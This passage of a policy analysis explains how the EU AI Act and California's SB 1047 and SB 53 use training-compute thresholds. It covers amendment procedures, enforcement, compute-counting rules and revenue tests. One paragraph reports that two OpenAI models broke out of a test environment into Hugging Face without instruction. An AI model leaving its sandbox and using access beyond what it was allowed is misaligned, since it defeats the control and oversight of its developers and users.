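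The number thus affects whether the company or the Commission has to act first. If it is the Commission, the delay could be serious, because a company that has published its model's weights cannot take back downloaded copies, even if the Commission designates the model six months later.

### How the Commission can change the figure

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a binding measure by which the Commission changes parts of an EU law, subject to objection by Parliament or the Council. The word "shall" means the Commission has a duty to act once a change is necessary, but the Commission also decides, at least initially, whether a change is necessary.

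The article mentions two developments that could justify a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". These can be reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering models of that ability. Better hardware lets many more developers exceed 10^25 while the leaders move far beyond it, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only the leaders.

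The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the second aim, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. Concern about danger favours the first aim, because a model does not become less able to help with a cyberattack when a more capable one is released. Article 51(3) lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold.

The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, and under Article 52(4) it can change the criteria in Annex XIII. It exercises these powers through delegated acts, which can alter only the non-essential parts of a law, so replacing the whole system with a revenue test, for example, would probably require new legislation.

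Article 97 sets out the procedure, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restated in July 2026. After consulting experts from the member states, the Commission adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council. The act takes effect only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months, and the act can take effect sooner if both say early that they will not object.

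Either Parliament or the Council can stop the act by objecting to it. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object. The Council needs a qualified majority, a large share of the governments that together represent most of the EU's population, so no single government can block a new figure. Neither institution can amend the figure. If the Commission proposes 10^26 and they want 5 × 10^25, they have to accept the proposal or reject it.

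Either institution can also take the power away from the Commission at any time. Otherwise it lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them objects.

If the Commission had adopted a new threshold at the start of December 2026, it would normally have taken effect in March 2027, or in June if Parliament or the Council had asked for more time. This is much faster than amending the Act, but a company could still plan, announce and finish a training run before the new figure applied.

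If the threshold rose to 10^26, the first company above would no longer need to rebut the presumption. An increase would not affect the second company, but lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 would bring its model under the presumption.

### Still 10^25 in late 2026

The threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus had just amended dozens of other provisions of the Act, and postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028. It did not amend Articles 51 or 52, Annex XIII or Article 101, which sets the fines for providers of general-purpose models. Article 51(3) appears in the Omnibus only in a restated list of powers to adopt delegated acts.

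The Omnibus made a small change for providers that rely on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer use an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into effect, to give a code for general-purpose models general legal validity. It still assesses whether the code is adequate and must publish the assessment.

The Commission had been considering a new threshold since at least February 2026, when LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In the same note, the Commission postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. If it keeps to that order, it may change the threshold before it updates the criteria for models below it.

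Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had called for an update but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months. That forecast suggests a reason to raise the figure, since a tier meant for the most advanced models would come to include many less advanced ones. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act since then.

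The Commission does not appear to have published the list that Article 52(6) requires, and there is no public record of a designation or a successful rebuttal. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish notifications or its decisions on rebuttals, and a model whose provider had successfully rebutted the presumption would not be on the list.

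Without the list, companies that build products on a model often can't tell whether its provider has the Article 55 duties. They can consult outside estimates of the model's training compute, but those don't show whether the provider submitted a rebuttal or whether the Commission accepted it.

Providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. This later deadline applies to Llama 3.1 405B if Meta made it available in the EU before 2 August 2025.

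### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for newer models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, its AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission says these talks remain its preferred first step.

The Commission's formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) traced them to four articles of the Act. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Corrective measures can include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

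The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another through which companies that build on general-purpose models can report a provider. These could help the Commission identify models below the threshold that match the best ones, since an employee may know of such a model long before the Commission does.

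In July, shortly before enforcement started, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment that no one had instructed them to leave. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. His complaint concerned a central purpose of the upper tier, whose duties include reporting serious incidents.

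On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers with models in the upper tier received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office must therefore have identified these providers, even though it had published no list.

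Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, did not name the companies. By 1 September they numbered in the dozens, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Many may have no model above 10^25, because the Commission can question any provider of a general-purpose model.

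On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that providers needed to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. There is no public record of the Commission recalling a model or fining a provider under these powers by early December.

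## How the EU counts training compute under the July 2025 guidelines

The 10^25 presumption works only if providers count their operations in roughly the same way. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the things to count, but neither it nor Article 51 explains how to count them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide the detail. They were published on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. They also contain two thresholds that are not in the Act, one for classifying a model as general-purpose and one for companies that modify another company's model. The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines since.

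### What enters the total

A provider generally counts all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Operations that directly update the parameters, such as pre-training and fine-tuning, always count. The guidelines do not name reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It still counts because it updates the parameters.

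Providers also count the operations used to generate synthetic data (training material that a model produces), unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes data they discard, so a provider that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten counts the operations for all 100. A provider that merges existing models, or starts from the weights of one, adds the compute used to train those weights.

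Providers can leave out the compute they spend on:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming, which do not improve the model
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments
- training a "parent" model for use in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores answers in reinforcement learning
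- repeating calculations to save memory

The Commission exempted public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. Read literally, the exemption would let a company lower its compute total by publishing data it had generated, though its competitors could then use that data too.

Every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can roughly double the speed of its chips, so the same cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about half the time.

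The Commission uses this broad count for models in the upper tier and to determine whether a model belongs there. For other models, it counts only operations that directly contribute to parameter updates.

### Two ways to estimate it

A provider can start from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's theoretical peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that peak they achieve on average. Suppose a company runs 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 59 days (about 5.1 million seconds). At 16-bit precision the peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second, and the company achieves 40% of it:

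4,000 × (5.1 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 8.1 × 10^24

The other method estimates compute from the model's architecture. The provider multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, forwards and backwards. Under the guidelines, the provider may use the estimate 6 × parameters × tokens for large language models that use all their parameters on every token.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), compares the two methods. The hardware method captures everything the chips do, but it cannot separate operations that count from others running on the same chips. The architecture method can, if someone understands every phase of training. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula also comes close to a detailed calculation that allows for long training texts, giving a result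 about 6% lower.

Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%. They must document their assumptions and give the figure to two significant digits in any notification. With a 30% margin, the true figure behind an estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. A provider with that estimate must keep monitoring but does not have to notify the Commission yet, even though the true figure may be above the threshold.

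### When to estimate

The first estimate is due before the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. Otherwise, the provider tracks its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

The Commission counts a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, including work done after release. A company cannot restart the count by giving an updated version a new name. The Commission's approach goes further than recital 111, which refers to activities "prior to deployment", so a provider that crossed the threshold only through updates after release could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission.

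Erben and colleagues considered how early a provider can know its total training compute. Estimates made three to twelve months ahead, when a company is planning its infrastructure, are very uncertain. They preferred the point when the company commits chips to a settled training plan, usually between a few days and two weeks before the run. Some developers may move to continuous training, which has no such point. For these developers, Erben and colleagues suggested notification when the company commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

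### A model that crosses the threshold after pre-training

Suppose the company with 4,000 chips is training a language model with 150 billion parameters. It pre-trains the model on 9 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on 20 billion tokens of example conversations. During reinforcement learning, the model then generates 4 trillion tokens of attempted solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The company discards half of them and trains the model on the rest. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on a token takes six.

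| Stage | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 150 billion × 9 trillion | 8.1 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 150 billion × 20 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| Generating attempts | 2 × 150 billion × 4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Training on half of them | 6 × 150 billion × 2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

(Automatic checks score the attempts, at negligible cost.)

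The company would report 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Without the generation step, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold, so the model crosses it only because the guidelines count synthetic data generation. Reinforcement learning accounts for about 27% of the total. That share is plausible, since Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025.

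If the company planned all this from the start, its first estimate would exceed 10^25, and it would have to notify the Commission before pre-training began. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only later, it would have two weeks to notify from when it knew the extra training would take the model over the threshold.

### The lower figure of 10^23

The Commission also uses compute to decide which models are general-purpose, and so subject to the AI Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright. Under its indicative criterion, a general-purpose model is one that was trained with more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the upper-tier threshold, and can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

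Recital 98 of the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough to count as general-purpose. To express this in operations, the Commission examined eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. A working paper earlier in 2025 had proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it because several of its original examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative.

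At Clark's 2024 prices, 10^23 operations would cost only about $100,000, so that threshold excludes far fewer developers than 10^25 does. But it is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech or only forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, even at 10^24 operations. A model below 10^23 can still qualify if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

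### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model someone else trained becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative threshold, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more operations. Under a fixed threshold, companies that modify large models would reach it with less data than companies that modify small ones.

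Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. Suppose a legal publisher trains the model further on 500 billion tokens of case law:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (500 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24

That is about 3% of the original compute, so the publisher does not become a provider. It would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to pass one third of the original compute. If it trained on 6 trillion, the modification would take about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the original, and the publisher would be the provider of a new model.

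Because Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would presume that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The publisher would have to notify the Commission and meet the upper-tier duties. The publisher's general documentation would have to cover only the modification and the new data.

Some developers do not reveal enough for anyone to estimate their models' training compute. When a company modifies such a model, the guidelines replace a third of the model's compute with a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for an upper-tier model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. If the original model used more than 10^25 operations, this substitute is lower than a third of the true figure, so the company can become a provider with less compute than if the figure were known.

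The test also leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 operations. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8.1 × 10^24 operations and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The second company has added 31% of the original compute, so it does not meet the one-third test, even though the total is 1.06 × 10^25. If the original developer had done the same work, it would have had to notify the Commission. The Commission could still treat the second company as a provider, since one third is only an indication.

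The Commission acknowledged that few modifications reached a third of the original model's training compute in 2025 and described the test as mainly forward-looking. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), another JRC study, examined a more direct test: comparing the model's abilities or individual answers before and after modification. This could detect a small but important change that a compute test misses, but it would require testing both versions.

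### The gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos found

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), published before the guidelines, examined four techniques developers could use to get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. It covered the AI Act, Biden's order and California's vetoed SB 1047.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Recommendation |
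|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Measurable general improvement from about 14.4% extra compute | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing a model, including distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute for similar ability | Regulate the new model if the old one is above the threshold, or allow for the saving |
| Expanding a smaller trained model | 20–76% less compute | Allow for the saving |
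| Using more compute when the model runs | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute in use | Take compute in use into account |

The 14.4% figure comes from a scaling law, which predicts that this much extra training reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, a large enough change to distinguish from chance. Pistillo and Villalobos did not want to count all fine-tuning, because it typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute and is very common. Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024.

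The guidelines close the fine-tuning gap for a model's own provider by requiring it to count all the compute it uses for fine-tuning. Another company becomes the provider of a model it modifies if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, a threshold the Commission chose instead of 15%. A modification using 20% or 30% could therefore make a model measurably better without making the company that modified it a new provider.

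Distillation remains a gap because the compute used to train a teacher model does not count toward the student's total. Suppose a company trains a 400-billion-parameter teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses it to generate 2 trillion tokens of private training data. Generating the data takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations, and training a 70-billion-parameter student on it takes another 8.4 × 10^23. The student's total is about 2.4 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the threshold.

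There is a reasonable case for leaving out the compute used to train an auxiliary model. Erben and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably work out how much of that training carries over into the model it helps to train. The tenfold saving is also a rough figure, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that it comes from experiments not designed to measure it. But Pistillo and Villalobos also recommend regulating any student whose teacher is above the threshold, which would not require an estimate of the saving.

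They also describe an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold and never releases, selling only the student. The guidelines may partly block this, because they treat a model as being on the EU market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. It is unclear whether training a student counts as such a process.

The guidelines partly close the gap for expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. The developer has to count the compute used to produce the original weights as well as the compute used after enlarging the model. But the guidelines do not adjust for the efficiency of expansion. By the paper's estimates, an expanded model with a total of between 2.4 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 operations could match one trained from scratch with 10^25, yet the presumption would not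 apply to it.

The total excludes compute spent running a model unless the provider uses the results for further training. A smaller model can often match a larger one if it uses more compute on each question, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. Erben and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that whoever deploys the model, rather than its developer, often chooses to use this extra compute. The Commission can still individually designate models that rely on techniques outside the count.

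### The Joint Research Centre's work on the threshold

The Joint Research Centre (2025) assembled a pool of outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and their work informed the guidelines. It published their six studies in October 2025. The studies express the researchers' views, not the Commission's, and the compute study differs from the guidelines in several ways.

Erben and colleagues propose requiring an estimate by both methods and using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Across 23 models, the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If one method gave 8.6 × 10^24 and the other 1.2 × 10^25, the mean would be about 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. A large difference would also alert regulators to a possible error or under-reporting. The guidelines require only one estimate, so regulators would have to ask for a second.

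On synthetic data, the study recommends excluding the compute used to generate any data that could be reused to train other models, whether or not that data is public. Otherwise, a company that generates its own data would have a higher total than one that trains on similar data from elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute. They would still count the compute for data that depends on the current state of the model being trained, so the attempts in the reinforcement learning example would probably remain in the total.

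The study also recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Its projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, too wide a range to be much help in planning a regulator's staffing.

Erben and colleagues thought a threshold based on training cost could feasibly replace one based on compute, but saw little advantage in it. Regulators would have to adjust it as chips became cheaper, and there is no agreement on whether to include salaries or failed experiments. They estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, somewhat less than Clark's estimate.

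Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining benchmark scores in areas such as science, mathematics and programming into one measure of ability. Regulators would compare a model's score with that of a reference model they had chosen. This method is closer to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but regulators could apply it only to a finished model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* offers a way to measure how widely people use a model, since biases in a popular model can do harm on a large scale.

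In the guidelines, the Commission called compute an "imperfect proxy" and said it might later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

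## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53's compute and revenue tests (2024–2025)

California's legislature first tried to regulate the largest AI models in 2024. Its bill, SB 1047, combined the 10^26 compute threshold from Biden's executive order with a test based on the cost of that compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but replaces the cost test with one based on the developer's revenue.

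### SB 1047's two tests

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, in its final form the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model could qualify in either of two ways:

- A developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, and the compute cost more than $100 million.
- A developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and that compute cost more than $10 million.

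Developers had to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training or fine-tuning, so a later fall in prices would not have exempted an existing model, but it would have raised the amount of compute a new model needed to reach the cost threshold. At Clark's March 2024 price, 10^26 operations cost $69.4 million before any allowance for failed runs, so a model needed about 1.44 × 10^26 operations to cost more than $100 million. If the price of compute halved, a new model would need about 2.9 × 10^26. The bill raised the dollar amounts each year with inflation, which would have raised the effective compute threshold slightly more.

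For fine-tuning, the compute threshold was at first harder to reach than the $10 million cost threshold. At Clark's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million.

The dollar floor was meant to reassure start-ups. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, stressed that only the Legislature could change the $100 million figure. But the bill required the state's Government Operations Agency to update both compute figures by regulation every year from 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency had to consider how much compute developers had used for models that seemed reasonably likely to cause serious harm, along with federal thresholds and comments from industry, academics and others. If it adopted no regulation, the original figures would stay in force.

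SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties on developers of models above its thresholds than Biden's order did. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and required an independent audit every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.

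### Newsom's objection to size and cost

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he described the debate as a choice between regulating by "the cost and number of computations" and evaluating a system's actual risks. He thought the bill took the first approach, and so would regulate even low-risk uses of large models but could miss smaller models that were dangerous.

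Newsom argued that SB 1047 missed some dangerous models, because a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, or more so. A law aimed only at expensive models could therefore give the public a "false sense of security", a phrase quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also thought the bill was too strict on large models, since it applied to even their most basic functions, regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

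Regulating by use is also difficult, as the EU had found with ChatGPT, because a developer does not control most uses of a general-purpose model. Newsom's point about small models is harder to answer, because no compute threshold can cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train. But he did not propose another way to identify such a model. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and asked three experts to lead a report on how the state should regulate.

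### What the California report concluded about compute

The three were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their group released a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill. They sorted possible thresholds by what they measure, with a comparison from another field for each:

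| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Comparable rule in another field |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Partial exemption from federal injury-record rules for firms with 10 or fewer employees |
| The cost of development | Compute or money spent on training | US air-pollution permits for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons a year |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
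| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

SB 1047's thresholds both measured the cost of development. A revenue test measures the developer.

The group did not recommend compute as the sole criterion. They concluded that compute thresholds, if lawmakers used them at all, might work best as an "initial filter" for finding developers that deserve a closer look. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) later quoted this passage. The group thought compute might still be the best measure of development cost, because spending and training dataset size are hard to compare between companies. They cited the EU's AI Act as a law that starts with compute but lets the regulator consider other criteria. They also wanted governments to be able to change a threshold's number or replace the measure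 altogether.

They were more sceptical of thresholds based on the developer, calling them "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". They wrote that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and gave China's DeepSeek as an example. Such a threshold could also cover huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

### LawAI's reply to the draft

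Two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, supported the group's preference for compute over developer size. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a response to the March draft, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggested pairing compute with capability tests. Compute would identify, with little effort, the models worth testing, and the tests would come closer to measuring the risk. They noted that any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, and that governments set them anyway.

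They recommended other ways to narrow a law, such as exempting small businesses or requiring them to report to the state but not to run the same evaluations as large companies. Adjusting the threshold is often a poor way to help one group of companies because it also changes the law's coverage of everyone else.

Their strongest advice was to provide for updates, because they argued that a law without them could soon cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or both. They expected legislators to worry that an agency making the updates would stretch its powers, surprise companies or lack the expertise. Their remedies included a clause stating which models the law is meant to cover, reviews at fixed intervals and enough money for expert staff.

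Arnold and Bernardo wrote that SB 1047's final draft had no updating mechanism apart from the inflation adjustment. This was wrong, because the final text required the Government Operations Agency to revise the compute figures every year. They were more accurate in warning that, without "key champions", California's next AI bills would probably leave out updating mechanisms.

### How SB 53's scope changed between July and September 2025

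Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was mainly about transparency. It did not ban the release of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut them down. The thresholds changed twice in the Assembly:

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53 with the July committee amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Money | More than $100 million of training compute | No test | More than $100 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
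| Who could change the scope | Government Operations Agency (compute figures only) | Attorney General | Attorney General | The Legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, 30% for repeat violations | Not yet specified | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the California report's conclusion that compute was an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate. According to the analysis, Wiener agreed "in response to these concerns" to add a second condition, the revenue test, which the committee said would avoid placing undue burdens on smaller start-ups. Anthropic had recently used the same $100 million figure in its own proposal for a transparency law.

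This was an odd response to the report. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested using compute to find models that deserved more scrutiny, and had warned against thresholds based on the developer. The committee nevertheless added one, which narrowed the law but did not help identify dangerous models that a compute threshold might miss.

The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes Wiener made to address the opposition's concerns. He raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The bill also no longer applied to a developer's smaller models. Under the July version, a single model above 10^26 brought all of a company's foundation models within the bill, although the company could explain why some posed no serious risk.

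Wiener also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the bill covered. The July text already limited that power. If the Attorney General found that poorly funded developers, or those well behind the leaders, might create catastrophic risks, he had to propose a solution to the Legislature rather than add them to the definition himself. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and makes recommendations, but only the Legislature can change them, so California has no equivalent of the European Commission's delegated acts.

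The Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the Los Angeles Times reported his veto of SB 1047. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold he had criticised but imposed much lighter duties, which suggests that he objected less to the number than to what SB 1047 would have required of companies above it.

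### The enacted definitions

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its scope depends on four definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

- A **foundation model** is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
- A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".
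- A **frontier developer** is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and has used or intends to use that much compute for it.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

A company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, because the compute it intends to use counts. The revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies under common control, so a large group cannot avoid it by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. An investor's revenue does not count unless the investor controls the developer or the same owner controls both.

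The compute total covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model, even if the company has already released the first version.

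SB 53's one-sentence rule for counting compute does not mention the generation of synthetic data, which the European Commission's guidelines count in many cases, and sets no margin of error. The law also does not require a developer to tell the state that it has crossed the threshold, so California may learn of a new frontier model only when its developer publishes a report on it.

### The duties in each tier

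Most of SB 53's duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with biological or similar weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

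| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use | Summarise catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
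| Risks from using models inside the company | No duty | Send summaries of risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Same duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework either |
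| Employees who work on safety incidents | Do not silence or punish them for reporting serious dangers | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |

The 15-day reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, while the urgent ones go to a suitable authority, such as the police.

Only large developers have to disclose the most revealing information. A smaller developer has to say which languages its model supports, but not whether it tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

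SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, from whom the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no report breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. Its employees can still sue over retaliation, seek a court order to stop it and recover their legal fees.

### A start-up with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue

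A start-up that trains a general-purpose language model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and had $50 million in revenue in the previous year is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It has to publish the basic report and disclose critical safety incidents, but it does not need a safety framework.

SB 1047 would have treated the start-up like any other developer. The start-up's training compute would have cost about $104 million at Clark's price, just enough to meet the cost test. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have imposed no duties on the start-up, because its revenue was below $100 million. The September changes therefore helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but added some duties for those with revenue below $100 million.

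The start-up has spent more on one training run than it earned in two years, so it must have investors or lenders. Their money does not count as revenue, so raising $5 billion in new funding would not change its duties. If its revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year.

### A rich company that stays below 10^26

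A technology company with $40 billion in revenue that had used 8 × 10^25 operations for its largest model would have no duties under SB 53, because revenue matters only once a developer has crossed the compute threshold. The same model would be at eight times the EU threshold.

The company could train ten separate models of this size without becoming a frontier developer, because SB 53 counts compute separately for each model. But if it used another 3 × 10^25 operations to improve one of them, that model would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the company would move straight into the upper tier.

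### A company that fine-tunes someone else's model

The hardest case is a company that builds on another developer's model. For example, a retailer with $2 billion in revenue might download a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it for customer service with 10^23 operations, a two-thousandth of the original compute.

SB 1047 set a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the retailer would have been far below it. The retailer is also far below the threshold in the EU's guidelines, which is a third of the compute used to train the original model. SB 53 has no threshold for fine-tuning, and commentators disagree about whether the compute from the original run counts toward the retailer's total.

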